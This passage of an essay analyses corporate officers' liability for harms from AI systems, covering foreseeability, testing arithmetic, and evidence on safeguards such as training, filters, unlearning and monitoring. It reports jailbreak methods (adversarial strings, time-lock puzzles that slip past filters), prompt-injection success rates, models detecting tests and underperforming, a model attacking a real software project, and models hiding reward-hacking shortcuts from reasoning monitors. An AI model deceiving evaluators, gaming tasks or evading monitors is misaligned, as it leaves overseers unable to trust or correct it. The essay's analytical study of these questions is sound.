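An awkward side effect of these rules is that a developer's silence can protect its competitors. If it publishes a weakness found in many models, they can no longer claim that nobody could have known, but if it fixes its own model and keeps quiet, they keep that defense and their users stay exposed.

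### A rival's better safeguard

In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand found that towing companies had lagged by not equipping their tugs with radios, although only one line had done so. He was writing about "available" devices, and anyone could buy a radio. A rival's safeguard may be secret or patented, or may work only with the rival's model, so it may not be available to other developers.

Under the new European directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one exists. The comparison can still count against a developer, because defectiveness depends on what safety people are entitled to expect, and people learn what to expect from similar products. Burton, interpreting the same rule in the old directive, thought a court should compare a product with others on the market without considering whether its maker could have matched them. On that view, if every other leading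 chatbot reliably refused to explain how to make a certain poison, a developer whose chatbot explained it would gain nothing by proving that it couldn't have made its chatbot refuse as reliably.

According to a German handbook by Count von Westphalen, which Burton quoted, a producer also cannot defend itself by arguing that customers rejected a safer but more expensive product, or that competitors ignore the standard too. In extreme cases, von Westphalen thought, the producer must stop making the product.

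In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts use an AI system's safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care when tracing a harm back to the people responsible. Courts would then need something to compare the architecture with, most obviously rival systems.

In an officer's trial, a rival's success would be strong evidence that prevention was not objectively impossible, but it would not prove that the officer could have achieved it. She might have asked to license the safeguard and been refused, or tried to copy it and failed. Records of those attempts would help her much more than a general statement that the rival has better engineers.

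### Techniques a few months old

Tesauro's example of research published in an obscure Manchurian journal gives AI developers little protection. Researchers post papers online in English within days of finishing them, and Chinese companies are among the leading developers. Burton had already suggested that Manchuria would be a bad example for a product the region was famous for.

A newly reported danger reasonably calls for a faster response than a newly reported cure. The evidence in *Feldman* shows how slowly a danger could come to light in medicine. A 1956 article reported that tetracyclines, the family of antibiotics that Feldman took, built up in the growing bones and teeth of mice. In 1959 another article reported dark stains in 40 of 50 children who had received massive doses. The company proposed a warning for all its tetracyclines in November 1962, but Feldman's drug did not carry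 one until December 1963. The company's expert said that only controlled studies could have settled the matter, and that permanent teeth forming in 1959 would take two and a half years to come through.

An AI developer does not have to wait like this, because it can try a newly published attack on its own model the same day. It will learn more from the result than from a debate among experts. An executive who left a published attack untested for months would be much like Starr, who never checked on his janitor.

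A developer needs more time to adopt a new safeguard than an established one. A method that works on a small model in a university may fail on a larger one, or block so many harmless questions that people stop using the product. The developer also has to fit it into a working system, which may take days for a filter and far longer for a change in training. The age of the research matters less than what the developer did after it was published. A company that promptly tested the university's method and found that it failed would have a good defense, even if another company later made it work.

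### Is there a duty to do safety research?

Courts have come closest to requiring research when a company only had to examine its own product or try something ordinary. The Ninth Circuit expected Hata to experiment with a cage, and Feldman's expert thought the drug company should have begun investigating in 1956. None of these cases required anyone to invent a new safeguard. Tesauro mentioned "stepping up experimentation and research investment" as one way for a producer to protect itself, but he also mentioned buying insurance.

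The law can still encourage research by deciding who pays for harm from undiscovered dangers. The judges in the asbestos case observed that the state of the art depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, and hoped that companies would spend more if they had to pay for dangers they failed to discover. A study for the European Commission came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that the defense for undiscoverable defects protects innovation, because companies can spend on research what they would otherwise spend on insurance, and pushes them to keep up with the latest knowledge.

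In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan suggests that the threat of lawsuits may discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies heavily on them to find those risks. This is plausible because an internal report about a danger can become the best evidence against the company that wrote it. The asbestos rule would weaken the incentive not to investigate, because a company would pay whether or not it had looked, but some incentive would remain because a report could still help prove recklessness or put an officer on notice. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits are not enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to make sure developers investigate properly.

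The problem is worse for AI than for antibiotics. University scientists could feed tetracycline to mice without the company's help, but outsiders usually can't examine the inside of a model whose parameters are secret. If the developer doesn't look, perhaps nobody can. A judge should therefore be reluctant to accept "nobody knew" as a defense, since the developer may have caused that ignorance by keeping the parameters secret and not looking.

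The officer doctrine already gives a judge grounds to refuse. An officer who knew about a danger and paid nobody to look for a solution would struggle to show the extraordinary care that Chief Judge Caffrey required. An officer would need records of a serious search that had enough staff and computing power to have some chance of success, even if it failed.

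## Does it matter that nobody can predict a model's outputs?

Even after her staff have searched hard for dangers, an executive can't predict what her model will write tomorrow. That is a weaker excuse than it sounds, because the judges in the officer cases never expected anyone to foresee a particular violation. They thought Dean Starr should have expected mice to leave a freshly plowed field for his warehouse, even though he couldn't have predicted which sacks they would reach.

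An officer can know that a model sometimes explains how to make a poison, and roughly how often, without being able to predict which replies will do so. That is enough to act on, because most safeguards don't depend on predicting single cases. Hata's cage would have kept out birds he had never seen, and a filter that checks every reply works even if nobody predicted which ones would be harmful.

### How broadly to describe the danger

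The more detail a description of an accident includes, the harder it is to say that anyone could have foreseen it. British judges faced this problem in two negligence cases and reached decisions that are hard to reconcile. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A lamp fell in, exploded and badly burned an eight-year-old boy. Nobody expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held the Post Office responsible because anyone could have expected a lamp to burn a child. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal ruled for the company because it thought an eruption was a different kind of accident from the splash that people might have foreseen.

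Lawyers in an AI case would have the same dispute. The prosecutor would say the company knew its chatbot sometimes gave harmful answers, which is true of every chatbot and doesn't help an officer decide what to do. The company would describe the conversation in such detail that nobody could have expected that exact conversation.

A sensible compromise is to describe the harmful behavior in the broadest terms that still suggest a safeguard. "The model helps users who say they are planning an attack" would qualify, because staff can write such conversations, see how the model responds, and retrain it or add a filter. No court has adopted this rule, but it is consistent with *Hata*, where the judges described the problem as birds and the remedy as a cage.

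### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose a model writes a billion replies a day and one in ten million is harmful. That makes about 100 harmful replies a day. If they occur independently, the count will fall between 80 and 120 on about 95% of days. The executive could therefore forecast the number of harmful replies quite well, even though nobody could predict which replies would be harmful.

She first has to learn the rate, which is harder. Suppose her staff test 300,000 replies, chosen to be typical of real use, and find nothing wrong. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn). This chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n clean tests, she can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. For 300,000 tests, that limit is one in 100,000, which still allows 10,000 harmful replies a day.

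| Clean tests | Highest rate they leave open | Harmful replies a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A model that fails once in ten million replies has a 97% chance of passing all 300,000 tests, and will then produce about 100 harmful replies on its first day. Its maker could not fairly call them a surprise, since the tests never ruled them out. The figures in the table also assume that the grader catches every harmful reply. If an automated grader misses half of them, 300,000 clean results are consistent with up to 20,000 harmful replies a day.

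Developers can do much better by choosing what to test. Suppose questions about poisons make up one in 10,000 of all questions, or 100,000 a day. If the staff spend all 300,000 tests on realistic questions about poisons and find no failures, the limit of one in 100,000 applies to those questions alone, which allows about one harmful reply a day. The same number of tests now gives a limit 10,000 times tighter, but only for a danger that someone thought to test for.

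Determined users also raise their chance of getting a harmful reply by asking repeatedly. If a harmful reply comes up once in 1,000 attempts, a person who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. That person would barely affect an average taken over ordinary users.

### What is hard to foresee

Some faults appear only when large numbers of people use a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway. A court would probably care more about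 how the company handled that warning than about the good test results.

Unusual inputs can also defeat a safeguard that works well in ordinary use. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a computer search to find strings of apparent gibberish that made models comply with requests they would normally refuse. They found the strings using models with public parameters, but some also worked on commercial chatbots. No tester would have thought to type these strings by hand. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards, which worked best in short exchanges, could also become less reliable in very long ones.

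The worst problem for testing is a model that behaves differently because it detects a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked them to tell which were which. Given one of each, the best of these mid-2025 models would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

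The arithmetic above assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. They aren't if the model detects tests and behaves better because of it, though a model can detect a test without changing its behavior. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, even 300 million clean results are little evidence of how it will behave for customers. The developer would have to make its tests hard to tell from real use, or monitor the model after release.

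An officer has the best excuse the first time a fault like this appears anywhere. Once someone has published it, she knows this kind of fault can occur, and her lawyers have to argue instead that no technique can prevent it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved several results that seem to support that argument.

### Training and the patient attacker

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Training can make the bad part's share very small, but a user can raise its weight with a prompt that resembles its output, because the model continues text in the same style. The paper proves that if the bad part has any share at all, some prompt will bring it out, and that longer prompts do so more reliably.

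A toy calculation shows why training helps less than one might hope. Suppose the bad part starts with a share of one in a million, and each well-chosen sentence an attacker adds to the prompt multiplies its odds by about 2.7. After 14 sentences, the bad part is more likely than not to control the reply. If further training makes its starting share a million times smaller, or one in a trillion, the attacker needs 28 sentences, which is only twice as many.

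The theorem assumes that the bad part keeps some share after training, and that it stays statistically different enough from the good part for each new sentence to shift the balance by at least some minimum amount. It also assumes that the user has room for a long enough prompt, so the result may not apply if a developer limits the length of conversations. Wolf and colleagues proved that a harmful prompt exists, not that anyone will find it or that ordinary users will stumble on it.

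An officer could use the theorem to argue that training that only makes a behavior rarer cannot stop every attacker. But the theorem is only about the model, so it would not show that she was powerless. It does not cover a separate program that blocks the reply, a staff member who closes the attacker's account after the tenth attempt, or a decision not to release the model.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

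Filters also have limits, which *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) examines. A filter usually has to use much less computation than the model it protects, or it would make every reply much more expensive. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a request inside a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a fixed amount of time however many computers work on it. The model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter does not, so the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

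Researchers have proved that for some models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that in some settings filtering the replies is also computationally intractable. Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that no one can do certain calculations efficiently.

The words "for some models" matter in court. A proof that some warehouses have no room for a cage would have helped Hata only if his was one of them. Likewise, the officer would have to show that her model could solve such puzzles and that the person who got the harmful reply had used one. Someone who asked ChatGPT about weapons in plain English did not use such a puzzle.

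A filter with as much computing power as the model could also solve the puzzle. It might double the cost of running the service, but Burger did not mention expense when he excused officers from doing the impossible. Ball and colleagues concluded that filters outside the model cannot make it safe and that developers have to build judgment into the model. They were recommending another technique, so their conclusion is weak evidence that no technique exists.

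The officer cannot conclude from the two theorems that training and filters must fail when used together. A filter may easily spot a prompt that defeats the training, and the model may still refuse a request hidden in a puzzle once it has solved the puzzle. Proving that the combination must fail would require showing that there is always a single prompt that defeats both. Even then, the officer could withhold the model.

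### A model can say "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why false answers are only partly inevitable, though they look even harder to avoid because a model trained on a finite amount of text can't know everything. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts by proving a lower limit on the error rate of a base model, one that has been through only the first stage of training. Apart from some correction terms, such a model makes false statements at least twice as often as it would mislabel statements if used to sort true from false. Birthdays are the clearest case, because no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts that appear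 once is a good estimate of the share the model has never seen.

This limit rests on the assumption that the model's probabilities roughly match how often things appear in its training text. A model can break that assumption by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues gave the example of a system that answers questions from a fixed database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". Such a system would never say anything false, but few people would pay to use it.

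"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of false answers largely to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's average score. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and deducting three points for a mistake. A guess with a 50% chance of being right then loses a point on average, while an answer with a 90% chance gains 0.6. For a confidence threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t).

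An officer could not call a false answer objectively impossible to prevent just because all models make mistakes, since her company chose how often the model should guess rather than abstain. She would have a better argument if the model had given the wrong answer with high confidence, because a rule to abstain when confidence is low would not have stopped it. Such a rule also helps less with harmful answers that are true, such as a working recipe for a poison. The model can refuse to give the recipe only if it detects the request, which an attacker will try to disguise.

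Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that it is sometimes possible to calculate in advance the step at which a model will fabricate something. In their example, a lawyer asks a chatbot for a brief on an unsettled question. They model the chatbot as a single attention head, the component that weighs earlier tokens when choosing the next one, with no randomness. The simplified chatbot repeats the facts for two steps, gives six steps of correct legal analysis, and then invents a case.

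The paper attributes the model's error to the unsettled question, but its numbers don't support this. Without the question in the prompt, the model produces the invented case after two correct steps instead of six. The model, which the paper describes as an intentional simplification, is also weak evidence about real chatbots with thousands of attention heads.

Their legal conclusion, that fabrication is a foreseeable risk, doesn't depend on the physics. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. Courts in several countries have since dealt with similar filings, so neither lawyers nor developers can now claim to be surprised that chatbots invent cases.

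### The developers who blamed the model

Two Chinese developers have tried to blame the model in a criminal court. Their app, Alien Chat, offered AI companions and ran on language models from abroad. Police arrested the developers in April 2024, and in September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit.

The evidence against the defendants included how often chats were obscene. Investigators picked 150 paying users at random and classed 3,618 of their 12,495 chats, or 29%, as obscene. According to the Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026), the obscene chats involved 141 of the 150 users. Because obscene chats were so common, it hardly mattered that nobody could have predicted a particular one.

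According to ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice*, a defense lawyer argued that the underlying models were already prone to explicit replies. He wanted experts to test whether pornography was the necessary result of the developers' system prompts, the standing instructions an app gives a model before each conversation. The appeal court adjourned in January 2026 pending expert opinions, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026).

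Someone could easily test this by sending the same user messages to the same models with and without the developers' instructions and comparing the rates. If the rate fell from 29% to 2% without the instructions, the instructions would be the main cause. If it fell only to 25%, the lawyer would be mostly right about the models. That might matter a good deal to a charge of producing obscene material, but it would be a poor impossibility defense, because the developers had chosen those models and offered them to customers. The app's review system checked the characters' backgrounds but not the chats. The instructions also included the words "explicit sexual content is allowed", which makes it hard to present the result as an accident.

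The developers lost their appeal on December 3, 2026. Beijing News reported in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026) that the court left both sentences unchanged but convicted them of producing and disseminating obscene material, where the trial court had found only production. Lawyers had argued over these terms from the start, and prosecutors first charged only dissemination. Convicting them of production treats the developers as makers of text that no person wrote. News reports of the judgment did not include the court's answer to the argument about the underlying models.

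In a similar case, a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, convicted a former game company programmer named Zheng and five others who had broken through a model's built-in limits and sold access to sexual chats and pictures. The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantive control over what the model produced, according to 法治日报 (Legal Daily)'s *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). The six received prison sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months.

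Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in the case, also warned against taking large counts at face value when setting a sentence. The service had generated more than 370,000 still pictures but taken in only about $24,000. Judges elsewhere will face the same difficulty if they have to count harmful replies from a chatbot with a billion conversations.

Both groups of defendants had worked to make the forbidden outputs common, so their convictions are little evidence of how a court would treat a developer who worked to make them rare. An American prosecutor would not need the officer doctrine against people like them, since their instructions to the model are good evidence of intent.

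### American rulings on foreseeability

American judges have so far considered foreseeability mainly in civil suits. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to the app's characters, killed himself. The company argued that it owed him no duty of care. Florida law imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm to others that they are in a position to control. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, held that Garcia had alleged enough to meet this test. She relied on allegations that the company knew of the app's dangers when it released the app, not on whether anyone could have predicted what a character would tell Sewell.

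This was an early ruling, in which the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

The company had also claimed that its chatbot's words were protected speech. Conway was not prepared to accept this at that stage. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question about whether a company that leaves a decision to a language model has expressed anything itself. Developers may find it hard to argue both that outputs are unpredictable and that they are protected speech, because insisting that nobody chose or foresaw the words makes them look less like the company's own.

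Two days before Conway's ruling, a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, decided a case in which the kind of error was not in dispute. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. Cason ruled for OpenAI for several reasons, including that the journalist had not believed the story. Walters also argued, in effect, that OpenAI was at fault for running a system it knew would make mistakes. Cason rejected this argument because it would amount to strict liability, and she noted that the company had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them.

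Under negligence law, a company that foresees a kind of error has to take reasonable care to prevent it, and may avoid liability if it does. An officer charged under *Park* would also be expected to foresee that kind of error, but reasonable care would not be enough to protect her, at least in a court that followed Caffrey.

As of early December 2026, no American court was known to have ruled on whether OpenAI should have foreseen a user's violence or suicide. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg let a suit proceed over a man who killed his mother and then himself, but he decided only whether the case should wait for an overlapping one in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Describing a suit over the death of a user named Joshua, the Tech Justice Law Project makes a claim about a kind of harm, calling such harms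 "foreseeable consequences of deploying inadequately tested AI products at scale".

In response to a suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and was not obliged to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This is a good reply to the claim that OpenAI should have warned someone, because a useful warning requires knowing who is dangerous. It is a much weaker reply to the claim that OpenAI should have trained ChatGPT to stop helping people who talk about shooting others, because the company would have needed to know only that some users would talk about it.

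## How well do present safety techniques work?

An executive and a prosecutor arguing over whether a safeguard could have stopped a harmful answer both need to know how often safeguards fail. As of December 2026, no AI safeguard has a failure rate that holds across all the ways people use a model, though researchers have measured several under narrower conditions.

### What a mature technique looks like

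Pasteurization also protects the public from an invisible danger. A dairy holds milk at 72°C for at least 15 seconds, or at 63°C for at least 30 minutes. If D is the time it takes to kill 90% of a type of bacterium at a given temperature, heating for time t leaves a fraction 10^(−t/D) alive. Regulators aim for a heating time of at least 5D for *Coxiella burnetii*, one of the most heat-resistant germs that people catch from milk, so that no more than one in 100,000 survives.

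Pasteurization therefore has a measured failure rate. Dairies also know that this much heat leaves some spores alive and doesn't prevent later contamination. Any competent laboratory can repeat the results, and a cheap test for an enzyme that the heat destroys shows whether a dairy heated a batch enough. Finally, regulators have agreed on a standard for how hot the milk must get, so a dairy owner and a prosecutor won't dispute it.

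Four reasonable tests of a mature technique are whether it has a measured failure rate, known limits, results that outsiders can repeat, and an agreed standard. These tests cover much of what a court would want to know, though they don't come from any statute. An officer who left out a technique that passes all four would be in much the same position as Hata without his wire cage. If a technique passes none, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that it would have prevented the violation, although a judge might still expect the officer to have tried it.

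Mature techniques still fail sometimes. The eggs that Judge Smith condemned in 1972 contained salmonella, although the name of the case suggests they had been pasteurized.

### Training for good conduct

Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers. They also use adversarial training, in which staff or other programs attack the model and the developer trains it to resist the attacks that worked. This training requires examples of a failure, so developers tend to fix weaknesses only after someone has found them. One crowdsourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts.

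How well this training works depends heavily on what the model is doing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) gives April figures for a model that can chat or work as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. In chat, the model wrongly answered harmful requests at a rate of 0.00, which rose to 0.01 or 0.02 when users tried to get around its refusals. On AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks for agents, the rate was 0.30. On AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions planted in material the agent reads can take it over, attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.33.

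A failure rate reported as 0.00 could be anything below half a percent, so a jury shouldn't take it to mean that the model never fails. One failure in every 300 dangerous requests would be reported as 0.00, yet failures at that rate would add up quickly on a popular service. Attackers can also try repeatedly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* collected developers' own figures for how often planted instructions took over a model within ten attempts. The rate fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained fairly high.

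A model may also be able to tell that an action is harmful and take it anyway. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, replayed the scenario. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers separately asked the model about such an attack, it often said that it would be harmful. An executive who has seen only her model's sensible answers to ethics questions therefore knows little about how it will behave as an agent.

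Model behavior seems to be improving. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such an improvement would help a company officer show that the company's efforts had some effect, but it would also raise the standard for the company's next model.

Some developers also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. They can remove harmful material from the training text, which seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. They can also use "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase a capability. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that had been trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods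 appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Hiding it offers much less protection, particularly if anyone can download and modify the model.

Researchers have measured how often safety-trained models fail on particular test sets, and outsiders can repeat some of the measurements because the test sets are public. The limits of safety training are only partly known, since people keep finding new attacks. No regulator has set an acceptable failure rate.

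### Does a rival's low guessing rate prove anything?

Training also affects how often a model makes things up. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions and measures how often a model that fails to answer correctly gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer in 59% of these cases at its maximum effort setting, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, the firm had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

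These percentages leave out the questions that a model gets right. If two models each knew half the answers, the one that guessed on 59% of the rest would be wrong on about 30 questions in 100, and the one that guessed on 4% would be wrong on 2.

If a false answer from the OpenAI model injured someone, a prosecutor would cite Google's 4% as evidence that OpenAI could have prevented it. OpenAI might reply that a model that guesses so rarely must be worse at everything else. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026) gives this reply some support, reporting that Argon scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's overall index of ability in October, when the leading model scored 58.

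Carbon is a better comparison, and it weakens OpenAI's reply. In November it scored 60, one point above Claude Opus 5.5 and about two below GPT-6.2 Astra, although it guessed far less than either. Not guessing counts for 5% of the index and adds about two points to Carbon's score. Without those points, Carbon would fall slightly behind Opus and further behind Astra but still be among the leading models.

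OpenAI could also argue that guessing is useful. GPT-6.2 Astra answered the second-highest share of questions correctly, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Many users would probably rather have an attempt than "I don't know". But this argument is about which product is better, and doesn't show that OpenAI couldn't have made a model that guessed less.

So it was very probably feasible, in the sense of possible, for OpenAI to reduce guessing, but it is harder to say by how much. The firm's questions are short and factual, and a model that rarely guesses on those may guess more often about drug doses. Even Google's best rate isn't zero, so the prosecutor would still have to show that a model that guessed less would have declined to answer the question that led to the injury. An expert could test this by asking Carbon the same question a few hundred times.

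### Filters on questions and answers

A filter, often a small language model, scores how dangerous each question or answer looks and blocks anything above a threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, the filter catches more dangerous exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones.

The clearest comparison of a model with and without filters is nearly two years old. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic ran 10,000 computer-written attacks against a model. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The filters also blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and increased the computation required by about 24%.

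How much such a figure helps a prosecutor depends on whether the company used the filter. If it did not, the prosecutor could argue that the filter would probably have stopped the harmful answer, since it stops 95% of similar attacks. As with Hata's cage, it would not matter that the filter was imperfect. If the company did use the filter, the figure is much less useful, because the harmful answer got through anyway. The question would then be whether the officer should have had a better filter or a second safeguard.

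Anthropic has since put a lot of effort into finding the gaps in its filters. It pays outsiders who find ways past them, and in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that could find at least as much as all of them combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared it with the rewards programs it ran on its biological weapons filters from April to September, and declared the goal met in October, nearly three months early. Anthropic can rerun such a system after every change to the filters, which it can't easily do with a crowd of volunteers. The system still can't measure how many gaps remain undiscovered, and Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

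The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls filters very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks. They are probably the AI safeguard most like pasteurization, because they have measured failure rates and developers understand the trade-off between catching more and blocking too much. But outsiders can seldom check the figures, because developers differ widely in how much they publish about their safeguards. There is also no agreed standard, and Anthropic applied its own when it paused new releases until its filters improved.

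### Tests before release

Testing helps an officer decide whether to release a model and which other safeguards it needs, but it doesn't stop a harmful answer. Developers and outside testers run capability tests, which measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, and conduct tests, which measure what it tends to do when nobody forces it.

Capability tests give clearer results. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that both OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had no active defenders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. The results therefore don't show what a customer could do with the models, but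 they make it hard for an OpenAI executive to claim later that she didn't know the models were dangerous.

Conduct tests are harder to interpret because many models can tell when they are in one. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the July incident with them, but they also wrote more often that they were in a test. Either better training or better detection of tests would explain the fall in attacks, and the two explanations imply very different behavior toward real targets. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) now has a section on models that recognize tests and deliberately underperform in them.

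Tests also become outdated. When Artificial Analysis revised its factual test in October, it removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, and rewrote some that were ambiguous or wrong. Tests with secret questions or answers now make up 60% of the firm's overall index. The secrecy stops developers from training their models on the answers, but it prevents other researchers from fully repeating the measurements.

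A test can also find a fault that the developer then fails to fix. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) traces that summer's security incidents partly to its models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. It deserves credit for publishing them, but in a trial under the officer doctrine they would look much like the FDA's letter to John Park about his Philadelphia warehouse, which showed that he had been warned.

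Testing is fairly mature for some dangerous capabilities but immature for how systems behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside audits have no standard form and that developers' safety frameworks, unlike risk rules for aviation or nuclear power, typically set no numerical limit on risk. Without such a limit, two honest developers could get the same test result and make opposite decisions about whether to release a system.

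### Monitoring what a model does and writes

After releasing a model, a developer can watch for misuse and for bad conduct by the model itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the software prompts Claude to assess the safety of the conversation, including whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

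On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger and more expensive classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. It also flagged 1% of harmless conversations. The classifier can make mistakes too, so the share of harmful conversations the method catches may differ from 78%.

Even a 1% false alarm rate creates a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the method catches 78% of harmful conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag 780 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the flags would be correct. Reviewers would have to rely on the urgency scores to decide what to read first. The check also comes after the answer, so it can lead to a closed account or a call to the police, but it can't stop someone from getting the dangerous answer that triggered it.

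Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers can read it for signs of trouble. This works only if the model writes down what it is really doing, and training can easily undermine that. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

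According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its actual work rose by 26%. If shortcuts themselves rose that much, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In that case, an executive whose safety reports covered only the model's written reasoning would have thought shortcuts were becoming less common when they were becoming more common.

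The run was small and did not produce a model that Google sold, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The explanation is still fairly convincing, because in a similar run where the penalty could no longer depend on the written reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Google cites the accident to illustrate why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer that ignored this published warning would have a weak excuse if its own monitoring failed for the same reason.

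Monitoring written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer therefore has to measure how well this safeguard works again for every new model.

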